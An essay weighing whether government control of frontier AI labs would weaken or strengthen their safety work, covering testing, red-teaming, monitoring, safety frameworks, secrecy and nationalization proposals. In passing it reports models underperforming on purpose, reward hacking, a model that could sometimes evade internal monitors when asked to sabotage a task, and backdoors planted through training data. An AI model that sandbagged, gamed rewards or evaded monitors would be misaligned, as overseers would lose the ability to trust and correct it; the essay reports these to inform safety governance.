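# Keeping safety expertise and practice intact when frontier AI moves into government hands

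## What safety work consists of at an AI lab, and the forms government control can take

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. In the United States, private companies build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs people to find out what harm a new model could cause or help someone cause, and to reduce the danger. A company's safety practice is the set of routines these people follow, including testing, alignment research, release rules and incident reports.

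The US government has taken a growing part in this work since 2023, and some people want it to do much more. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that rivals people at every mental task. Such a programme would put the labs' safety teams under new management, and probably under tight security restrictions. Whether their work got better or worse would depend largely on who employed them, who could see their findings and who could overrule them.

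### What the safety staff do

Much of the work is testing for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas in which AI could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless and some models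 may underperform on purpose.

These thresholds were seriously tested in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. Eleven days later, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a Critical rating. The 2025 framework had called for a halt to development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. It is debatable whether a partial pause under tighter controls meets that wording,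 and outsiders can debate the question because OpenAI published both the rule and its response.

In red-teaming, a lab arranges attacks on its own models. Staff, invited outsiders and automated attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that earlier fixes still worked, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). One goal in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is an internal red team that finds more flaws than all the participants in the company's bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws.

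Alignment research is concerned with whether a model does what its developers intend and stays responsive to human oversight. A common problem is reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. OpenAI describes improving the scoring to catch this, and training models to be honest about their actions and limits. Researchers then measure the results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal workings, so that they can judge the model by more than its behaviour.

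Safety work includes monitoring models while they run. At OpenAI, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or a piece of one) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If a critical security breach looks likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. New management, public or private, would have to decide whether to keep devoting this much computing power to safety and whether to preserve the authority to interrupt research.

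AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out how test results affect their decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models. Companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has treated the strictest measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that being candid about this is better than making commitments the company would not keep. It also says that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European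 Union, so part of this practice is no longer voluntary.

Leaders of a private lab can overrule its safety staff. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but company leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Both the board and the trust must approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels that call for extra protection. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the framework's new governance section is thin and that it relies heavily on internal judgement.

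When a lab releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a technical report on its tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks, alignment and how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning, along with evaluations by two outside bodies. Labs sometimes publish unfavorable findings in these cards. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The report covers some models that only Anthropic's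 staff use.

### Who checks the work from outside

Government institutes and independent evaluators can see what the public cannot, but only with the lab's permission. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, was formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have joined the companies that let it test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, as do METR and Apollo Research outside government. Anthropic acknowledges the problem of depending on developers in its rules for choosing reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may hold no financial interest in the company, and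 their income and reputation should not depend entirely on pleasing AI developers.

Academics work mostly from what labs publish and from experiments on released models. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers in Norway compared one Anthropic system card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how much of the reporting an outsider could verify. They did not test the models, so their study depended entirely on labs publishing system cards.

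Journalists use the same documents and also interview people. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in the Cairo Review, relies on press reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. The government then temporarily restricted access to the model. A company that hosts a model can evidently also act as a check on it.

Courts and whistleblowers can also get access to unpublished material. A judge can order a company to hand over documents in a lawsuit, and an employee may already have them. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and offers more than one recipient, including a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*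 (2026) asks Congress to write whistleblower protections and yearly independent audits into federal law.

### Company secrets and state secrets

Labs already withhold a great deal, so a fair comparison with a classified project starts from partial openness. Anthropic (2026) publishes its Frontier Safety Roadmap with redactions that protect intellectual property and avoid describing its defences to attackers, while all full-time employees get the complete text. At least 200 employees see its unredacted Risk Reports. In the public versions, the company discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason for it. If a report covers a model able to automate AI research, and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the conclusions, Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer. It calls this outside review an experiment because no established organizations do this kind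 of work.

AI companies also use some of the vocabulary of state secrecy. Anthropic's staff have clearance levels, and the security plans it published in October 2024 include "multi-tier compartmentalization" to limit the damage from a break-in or a disloyal employee (Anthropic, 2026). The company now also recommends internal compartments to prevent sabotage by AI models.

In government, a clearance is official permission for a named person to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. Compartmentalization limits each cleared person to the information needed for their own task, so a top-secret clearance does not give access to every top-secret file. For example, an engineer may know one component thoroughly but not be allowed to ask about the one next to it.

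A more fundamental difference is who may lift the secrecy. A company can publish its commercial secrets whenever it chooses, share them with an evaluator under contract, or give them to a rival if a shared danger seems to warrant it. An employee who leaks them risks dismissal, a lawsuit and in some cases prosecution, but US law protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected offence. Classified information stays secret until an authorized official decides to release it, even if the company produced it and wants to publish it. Unauthorized disclosure can be a crime, and losing a clearance can end a career in classified work.

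Some lab safety work already involves this system. OpenAI plans to consult the US government on how to handle any sign that a model could help with nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic's rules for outside review give reviewers everything except what the law forbids the company to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. That exception is small while the law forbids little. If the government classified the core of a lab's work, the exception could cover most of a Risk Report, unless the reviewers held clearances.

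### How far state control can go

State control means government power over how a model is built, tested, released or used, whether or not the government owns the lab. The Cairo Review predicts that this control will grow in stages. Officials will first be able to see what labs are doing, then gain a say over particular releases, and then take part in the work itself through classified projects and military dependence. The government would seize a lab only if these steps failed, or in a crisis. Growth in control without seizure is called soft nationalization, and the magazine's analysis describes it as "already underway" in the United States.

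| Form of control | Who employs the safety staff | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | The company | Company leadership |
| Testing before release | The company; the state has testers of its own | Company leadership, and an agency too if the law lets it block a release |
| Contracts | The company | Company leadership, under pressure from a customer who can leave |
| Equity stake | The company | Company leadership, with state influence that depends on votes and board seats |
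| Compelled production | The company | Officials, as far as the statute and the courts allow |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The contractor | The laboratory's director, then the sponsoring agency |
| Outright ownership | The government or a state corporation | Agency heads and the president, unless Congress provides otherwise |

Reporting requirements leave decisions with the lab. A 2023 executive order required companies to notify the government before training models with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their red-teaming. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order never required any particular test, and it was repealed in January 2025.

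Testing before release can be advisory or carry a veto. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI's evaluation compulsory for the most capable models without giving the centre power to block them. Under this proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the testers missed their deadline. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary route for classified testing. But the government's formal powers are a poor guide to its influence over releases. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it limited the model's first release to a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.

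A government can influence a lab through a contract's payments and terms of use. The lab can refuse a term, and the government can then walk away or retaliate, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed. At Anthropic, at least, a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts for consistency with the safety policy. The effect of an equity stake is harder to predict. President Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI labs in June 2026, and his administration had already bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel without taking a board seat. A passive shareholder like this has little formal power over a safety team, but a company may still hesitate to defy an owner that also regulates it.

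The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government stronger powers. The president can compel companies to accept national defence contracts and can direct the supply of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use these powers to claim so much computing capacity that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalization without a change of ownership. Lawyers dispute whether the Act permits this without action by Congress or the courts. Safety staff would keep the same employer, but their advice to refuse government work would carry less weight because the company could no longer refuse it.

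The contractor-operated laboratory is an older American arrangement. The Energy Department owns the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and contractors run them; the University of California managed Los Alamos from 1943 to 2006. The contractor hires the scientists and the safety staff. The department pays the costs and a fee, sets the safety and security rules, keeps its own officials on site and can give the contract to someone else. An AI lab on this model might keep its managers and researchers while the state owned the data centres and the trained models. Its staff would not be civil servants, so they would have some distance from the agency overseeing the lab and could be paid above government scales. Their employer's income would still depend on satisfying that agency. The agency would also have a dual mandate, because it would have to both deliver the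 technology and judge whether it is safe.

Under outright government ownership, safety staff answer directly to the state, with no company in between. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AI development, proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models. Without such a law, the officials who ordered the programme would have the final say on safety objections.

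## The case that government control would weaken AI safety work

Few opponents of a government AI project make safety work their main subject. Some fear a dictatorship and others a stagnant industry, and several distrust the private labs just as much. Their arguments still combine into a case that safety practice would suffer:

1. A classified project shows its evidence to few people, so mistakes survive that outside critics, or colleagues in another compartment, would have caught.
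2. A national race makes delay look disloyal, so people who see a danger keep quiet or lose the argument.
3. A government that builds the system itself has nobody above it to regulate it.
4. A single project leaves no rival labs to expose its errors or show a safer way to build.

If these premises are all true, dangerous errors would last longer in a government project than they do in private labs. The premises cover four ways to catch or correct an error: criticism, staff objections, regulation and competition. Any one of these might be enough to correct an error, so the claim that errors would go uncorrected needs all four premises. The milder claim that safety work would get worse could rest on just one, as long as government control brought no offsetting improvement.

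### Fewer people to check the work

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives the fullest account of the damage secrecy could do. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He expects the first lab to build it to hide it for months while using it to speed up its own research. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. He expects the White House to bring in few outside experts because each one might leak.

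Having few people involved matters because so much would depend on judgement. A model's good behaviour might be faked, or might break down in conditions that nobody had tested. Staff might propose a redesign that would make its reasoning easier to monitor but take much more time and money and greatly reduce its performance. Leaders who heard no outside criticism could easily persuade themselves that the model was probably fine.

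Kokotajlo wants labs to publish a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a lab uses internally, while keeping the trained models secure. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to AI safety. That range is a guess, but it shows how much he thinks secrecy would hold back safety work.

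He used to think openness was dangerous because it would encourage rivals to race. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race anyway, and that China's government would learn about a secret project by spying on it. Secrecy would mostly keep out critics if he is right about the spying, but if he is wrong, letting in thousands of outsiders could give away part of a real lead.

The project in AI Futures Project's scenario belongs to a private company that shares its secrets with the White House, so most of this objection applies to any lab that hides its best models, whoever owns it. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new frontier capability, and he expected them to silo their staff more tightly. Classification would make the secrecy worse because the lab could no longer end it on its own.

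### Why a race could silence objections

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. These are the two assumptions that make such a race attractive.

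On those assumptions, losing control of the system would be more harmful, because a machine able to overwhelm the great powers' armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. It would also be more likely, because a decisive lead requires very fast progress. Methods of control that worked on one system might fail on a much more capable one, and researchers would have little time to replace them. Competition would also push states to move resources from control research to capabilities. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

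Their example shows how little a safety team's findings might count. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and they consider that outcome just as bad. A state concerned only with its survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. If the safety team then showed that the true risk of losing control was 15 percent, the decision would stay the same. The officials would see anyone who still argued for stopping as arguing for the greater danger to the country. Kokotajlo expects a president who is in on the secret to respond to a whistleblower with "Traitor!"

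*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. During the Cold War, some people preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat by communism. Officials in an AI race might likewise "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind.

Katzke and Futerman deny that states are trapped in such a race. In their model, which uses illustrative numbers, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state should therefore hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The pressure on safety staff would then depend heavily on what officials believed about China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and note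 that Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also warn that talking about a race could start one.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that a government project would intensify the race, but they find the effect unclear in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. Pooling the West's computing power could widen the American lead, and a country well ahead has more room to slow down later. But China might centralize its own work in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson add that, even with a larger lead, it might be politically harder to pause a project founded to beat China at the crucial time, between human-level AI and superintelligence. That possibility matters most for safety staff, because a pause is the most drastic measure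 they can ask for.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing, and only indirectly against state ownership. Most of its argument would apply to private labs in a hurry but not to a government project with no rival. In the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races sometimes arose purely between companies, especially when states did not intervene. More often, states raced each other through their companies, and the race could lead the firms to ignore or minimise safety.

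American politicians also use the race as a reason to keep the government out of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." But OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 showed that a company with strong competitors can still stop some of its work. Nobody knows whether officials in a declared national race would allow a similar pause.

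### A builder with no regulator above it

Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could shut down a project the president supported. The president could not evaluate the safety case personally and would have reason to keep out most of the people who could do so. This is a prediction about how one administration would behave in an emergency, but there is also more general evidence that responsibility for an industry affects a regulator's judgement.

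Adam Thierer makes part of this case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He says almost nothing about testing, alignment research or safety teams. He opposes government equity stakes, profit-sharing deals and outright ownership, arguing that all of them would replace competition with political choices about which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He also argues that companies would put their effort into pleasing officials, the United States would lose ground to other countries, and the government could control what people learn from AI. He prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations.

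The part of his case relevant to safety draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote about public utility regulation in 1971. Kahn observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies it relies on. He later joined the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and decided that only abolishing it would serve consumers. Those regulators only supervised private firms, whereas an agency that ran its own AI project would have more to lose from a bad safety finding because it would have to admit its own fault. The Atomic Energy Commission, which a later section examines, had a dual mandate of this kind.

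R Street Institute also describes how the government used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials will evidently overrule managers for political reasons, but an owner with that power could protect an expensive safety team in the same way.

Thierer's argument also fits badly with the fear of a reckless race. He expects government control to bring lengthy reviews, licensing and stagnation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect a national project to rush, with "minimal time for caution", which they think would make problems harder to notice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI worldwide. They list bureaucracy as something that might make a national project race less. A project could be slow to buy computers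 and still make hasty safety decisions, but anyone who makes both criticisms has to explain why the delays would never give the safety staff more time.

Of the four premises, this one applies least to private labs. When the government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, it overrode a company that had already judged the model ready for release. The Cairo Review describes how intelligence agencies, cloud providers and White House officials improvised the decision, with no settled rule about who had authority. The process was flawed, but it was a check from outside the company. If the government ran the project, one part of the state would have to impose such a restriction on another.

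Saying that the state has no superior is still an exaggeration, because Congress controls the money, judges can hear lawsuits and voters can replace a president. But none of them can act on a danger they have not heard about, which is why much of the case for this premise depends on secrecy.

### One project without rivals

Forethought makes the most careful argument that a monopoly would weaken safety work. Competing labs employ people who can recognise a rival's dangerous shortcuts and who gain by exposing them. Labs may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, or build safer systems because customers want them. Merging the labs into one project would remove these incentives. The government could write substitute incentives into the project's rules, but it could also repeal them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors may go out of business.

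Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose centralization, mainly because it would concentrate power. With fewer independent experts examining models, insiders could more easily build one with secret loyalties to a small group, and a coup would become more likely. They also doubt that a single project would do much to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They stress that they could be wrong about all of this, and they would reconsider if, for example, China could not speed up in response, or if regulation failed to restrain racing between private labs. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and a reader who puts it much higher might accept more concentration of power for even a small gain in control over AI.

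The claim that rivals would expose each other's errors is plausible, but Forethought gives no example of a lab doing so. Having more labs can also make things worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome for everyone. Barnett and Scher add that a halt might be easier to organise with fewer developers. They oppose a national project but do not endorse the labs it would replace, since they rate the risk of losing control as equally high under lightly regulated private development.

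### What evidence would count against the case

The case that government control would weaken safety work must show that a government project would be more secretive or hurried than the private labs at the time, which are also secretive and hurried. The table gives observations that would refute each premise when the project is compared with those labs.

| Concern | The premise would be false if |
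|---|---|
| Secrecy | Cleared staff and reviewers found serious flaws as often as an open lab's staff and outside critics do |
| Racing | Officials who believed a rival was close still granted pauses that safety staff asked for, and those staff kept their influence |
| Monopoly of authority | Congress, a court or an independent agency stopped a government training run against the wishes of the people in charge |
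| Monopoly of development | Teams inside one project exposed each other's errors as readily as rival companies do |

Researchers could start testing the last of these premises now by collecting the serious flaws found in frontier models since 2023 and recording who found each one: the lab's own staff, a government tester, an academic, a customer or a competitor. If competitors found very few, the loss of rival labs would matter less than Forethought suggests. If academics and other outsiders without clearances found many, the argument from secrecy would be stronger. Nobody can test the other two premises on AI until a government runs its own frontier project, so the best evidence about them comes from older programmes, chiefly in nuclear weapons and spaceflight.

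## The case that government control would strengthen AI safety work

Supporters of government control think a private lab is badly placed to keep AI safe, even if it takes its safety staff seriously. If it stops to fix a problem, its competitors overtake it. If foreign spies steal its model, they can run it without the safeguards. The lab also knows less than the government about weapons and hostile hackers, and it has little commercial reason to fund research that no customer needs yet. The government could end the competition between American labs, guard their models, share what its intelligence agencies know, pay for the research and order development to stop.

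People at opposite ends of politics reach this conclusion, some because they want to beat China and others because they want to take AI away from billionaires. A safety researcher's job would be very different in the institutions that each group proposes.

### Aschenbrenner's merged lab

Much of the debate goes back to June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that OpenAI regarded this as a leak.

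"The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, forecasts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers might not become government employees. The chapter expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

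Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a clear lead can take time to work on safety problems before it builds the next system, or, in his words, "spend some of our lead." Competing labs could do this only by agreement, because a lab that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. If the labs were merged into one government project, it could decide to wait and set the same pause thresholds for everyone in it. But if China steals the model, the lead disappears, and the world depends on whatever precautions China takes. He thinks security alone is almost enough to justify the project.

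He doubts that ordinary regulation could cope once AI was rapidly improving itself. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because of ambiguous warning signs in their alignment tests, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He does not say what they should do, but he wants a government chain of command to make the decision. Courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American power for centuries, he argues, while the labs' special governance structures collapsed at their first test. He admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent, and that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize one.

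Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project still has time to come true. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that, by 21 May 2026, the labs had not merged and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to create one. The idea has some sympathy inside the industry. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that in early 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had long felt it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current course.

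### What the state could add

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives a more practical account of the same idea. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They wanted to know what problems any government-backed project would have to solve, and they did not settle on a legal form for it.

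The main worry in Harris and Harris is theft. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws in the company's systems. One gave access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of its most valuable model. The other would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers unnoticed. He said that staff had reported both flaws and that nobody fixed them for months. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Readers cannot check this, because the sources are anonymous and much of the text is redacted.

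The labs themselves provide better evidence for a weaker claim, that securing more dangerous models will probably require government help. In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its main security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or employees compromised by a foreign state, arguing that the models of the time did not warrant that much protection. For more dangerous models, Anthropic cites a RAND study of the security needed to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND found that this level of security was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community.

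Security and alignment also overlap. A former Israeli intelligence operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a hidden Russian or Chinese backdoor, planted through the training data. A safety team could test such a model carefully and approve it without knowing that someone else controlled it. The labs do not regularly receive intelligence about who is attacking them and how, so Harris and Harris want the government to brief them and declassify useful information quickly.

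They also want public money for research on controlling superintelligence. They argue that companies mostly use control techniques to protect their brands and have little market incentive to develop methods that would work on much more capable systems. This was too harsh as a general description, at least by 2026, since OpenAI now spends heavily on monitoring its own models, which protects the company as well as everyone else. The argument is stronger for research that might take years and help every lab equally.

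The project Harris and Harris propose would have a technically expert official for AI control, with some authority over development and direct access to the project's leaders. Major training decisions would need approval from separate people responsible for strategy, security and control. The project could halt development after a serious breach, if control looked too difficult, or if oversight was close to failing. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems, and overseers would talk to them directly. Harris and Harris were told that policy staff at some labs filter what officials hear.

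Much of this would improve on current practice, but little of it requires the state to run the labs. Harris and Harris themselves recommend that the National Security Agency help all the labs with security, with or without a national project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, makes the similar point that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy them from private producers. The comparison is imperfect because an AI model, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a hard drive, but it puts the burden on supporters of a takeover to explain why help and regulation would fail.

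### Public ownership as a democratic demand

Proposals from the left start from who owns AI and whom it serves. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that OpenAI and Anthropic began with promises to develop AI safely but then gave in to market pressure. They propose that if investors desert the companies, Congress should turn their research into something like national laboratories, and local or regional public bodies should run the data centres as utilities.

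Schneier and Sanders's proposal would remove some of the pressure on safety staff, because the laboratories would have no shareholders, would cooperate instead of competing, and would aim to make AI useful rather than to replace people with AGI. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open and transparent, so outsiders could examine them.

Aschenbrenner would regard that openness as helping China. His project aims to reach superintelligence first and keep it secret, while Schneier and Sanders think AGI is a fanciful goal. They do not discuss how to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, or what a public laboratory should do if it built something too dangerous to publish. They would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone dissatisfied leave, so the laboratories could lose the people best able to judge the danger. Their plan is designed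 for a market collapse and offers no way to bring a profitable lab under public control.

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take AI companies from their owners without payment, and without waiting for a collapse. As evidence that the owners cannot be trusted, he cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 percent. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more narrowly that any public bailout should lead to public ownership.

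Confiscation would face a legal obstacle because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. The Defense Production Act, the law Ackerman chose, also creates a political problem because it gives its powers to the president. Ackerman is alarmed that AI is already becoming embedded in the security state, and without new laws to give Congress or the public a say, seizure could hand the labs to the officials he distrusts. The democratic case for government control needs rules about who may see the safety findings and act on them, which a change of owner would not supply.

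### Anthropic's promise to pause

Both groups believe that a private lab's safety commitments will give way to competition. The best evidence is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise from its first safety policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

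Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that clear capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also unclear, and more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. Meanwhile, federal politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection against the best state hackers.

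Anthropic also cited competition as a reason. In the new policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

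Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. In April 2026 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

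In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes too far. Anthropic weakened a promise about the future, and wrote that it had not yet faced the choice between pausing alone and carrying on. A lab can also still stop some of its work, as OpenAI did that August. But a safety team can no longer point to a rule that requires Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Competition is a large part of the reason, so the premise of the case for government control still holds in this narrower form.

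This argument supports government action more clearly than government ownership. Anthropic prefers to have outside bodies decide whether every frontier developer's safety arguments are good enough, with national rules that match across countries. A careful lab could then wait without losing ground to competitors under the same rules. Aschenbrenner objects that regulators would be too slow, so the choice between regulation and ownership depends partly on how fast AI improves.

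### The same pressure between states

Anthropic's reasoning can apply to a government with almost no changes. A merged American project would end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic but not the race with China, which Rendall and colleagues warn could also become a race to the bottom on safety.

The US military has already described the trade-off in these terms. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. In a speech that month, he promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes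 Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Hegseth was writing about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, mostly from private companies, and he praised competition over central planning. His memo does not show how a national AI project would treat its safety staff, and another department might run one differently. But it shows that a likely sponsor of such a project regards testing as a source of delay, and that safety rules would need the force of law to stop that sponsor from waiving them.

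Aschenbrenner answers that a large enough lead would relieve the competitive pressure. But officials would have to know how large the lead was. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. If a government demanded clear evidence of its lead before pausing, as Anthropic now does, it might never get that evidence. Harris and Harris would extend the lead by delaying China's progress, which they admit could escalate the conflict. They also expect competition to push the project to deploy systems before it knows how to control them.

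If officials did give up a promise to pause, fewer people could object. Anthropic's critics could attack its decision because the company published the old policy, the new one and its reasons. One of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, later resigned and publicly accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Ackerman recounts. In a classified project, both the rule and the decision to drop it could be secret.

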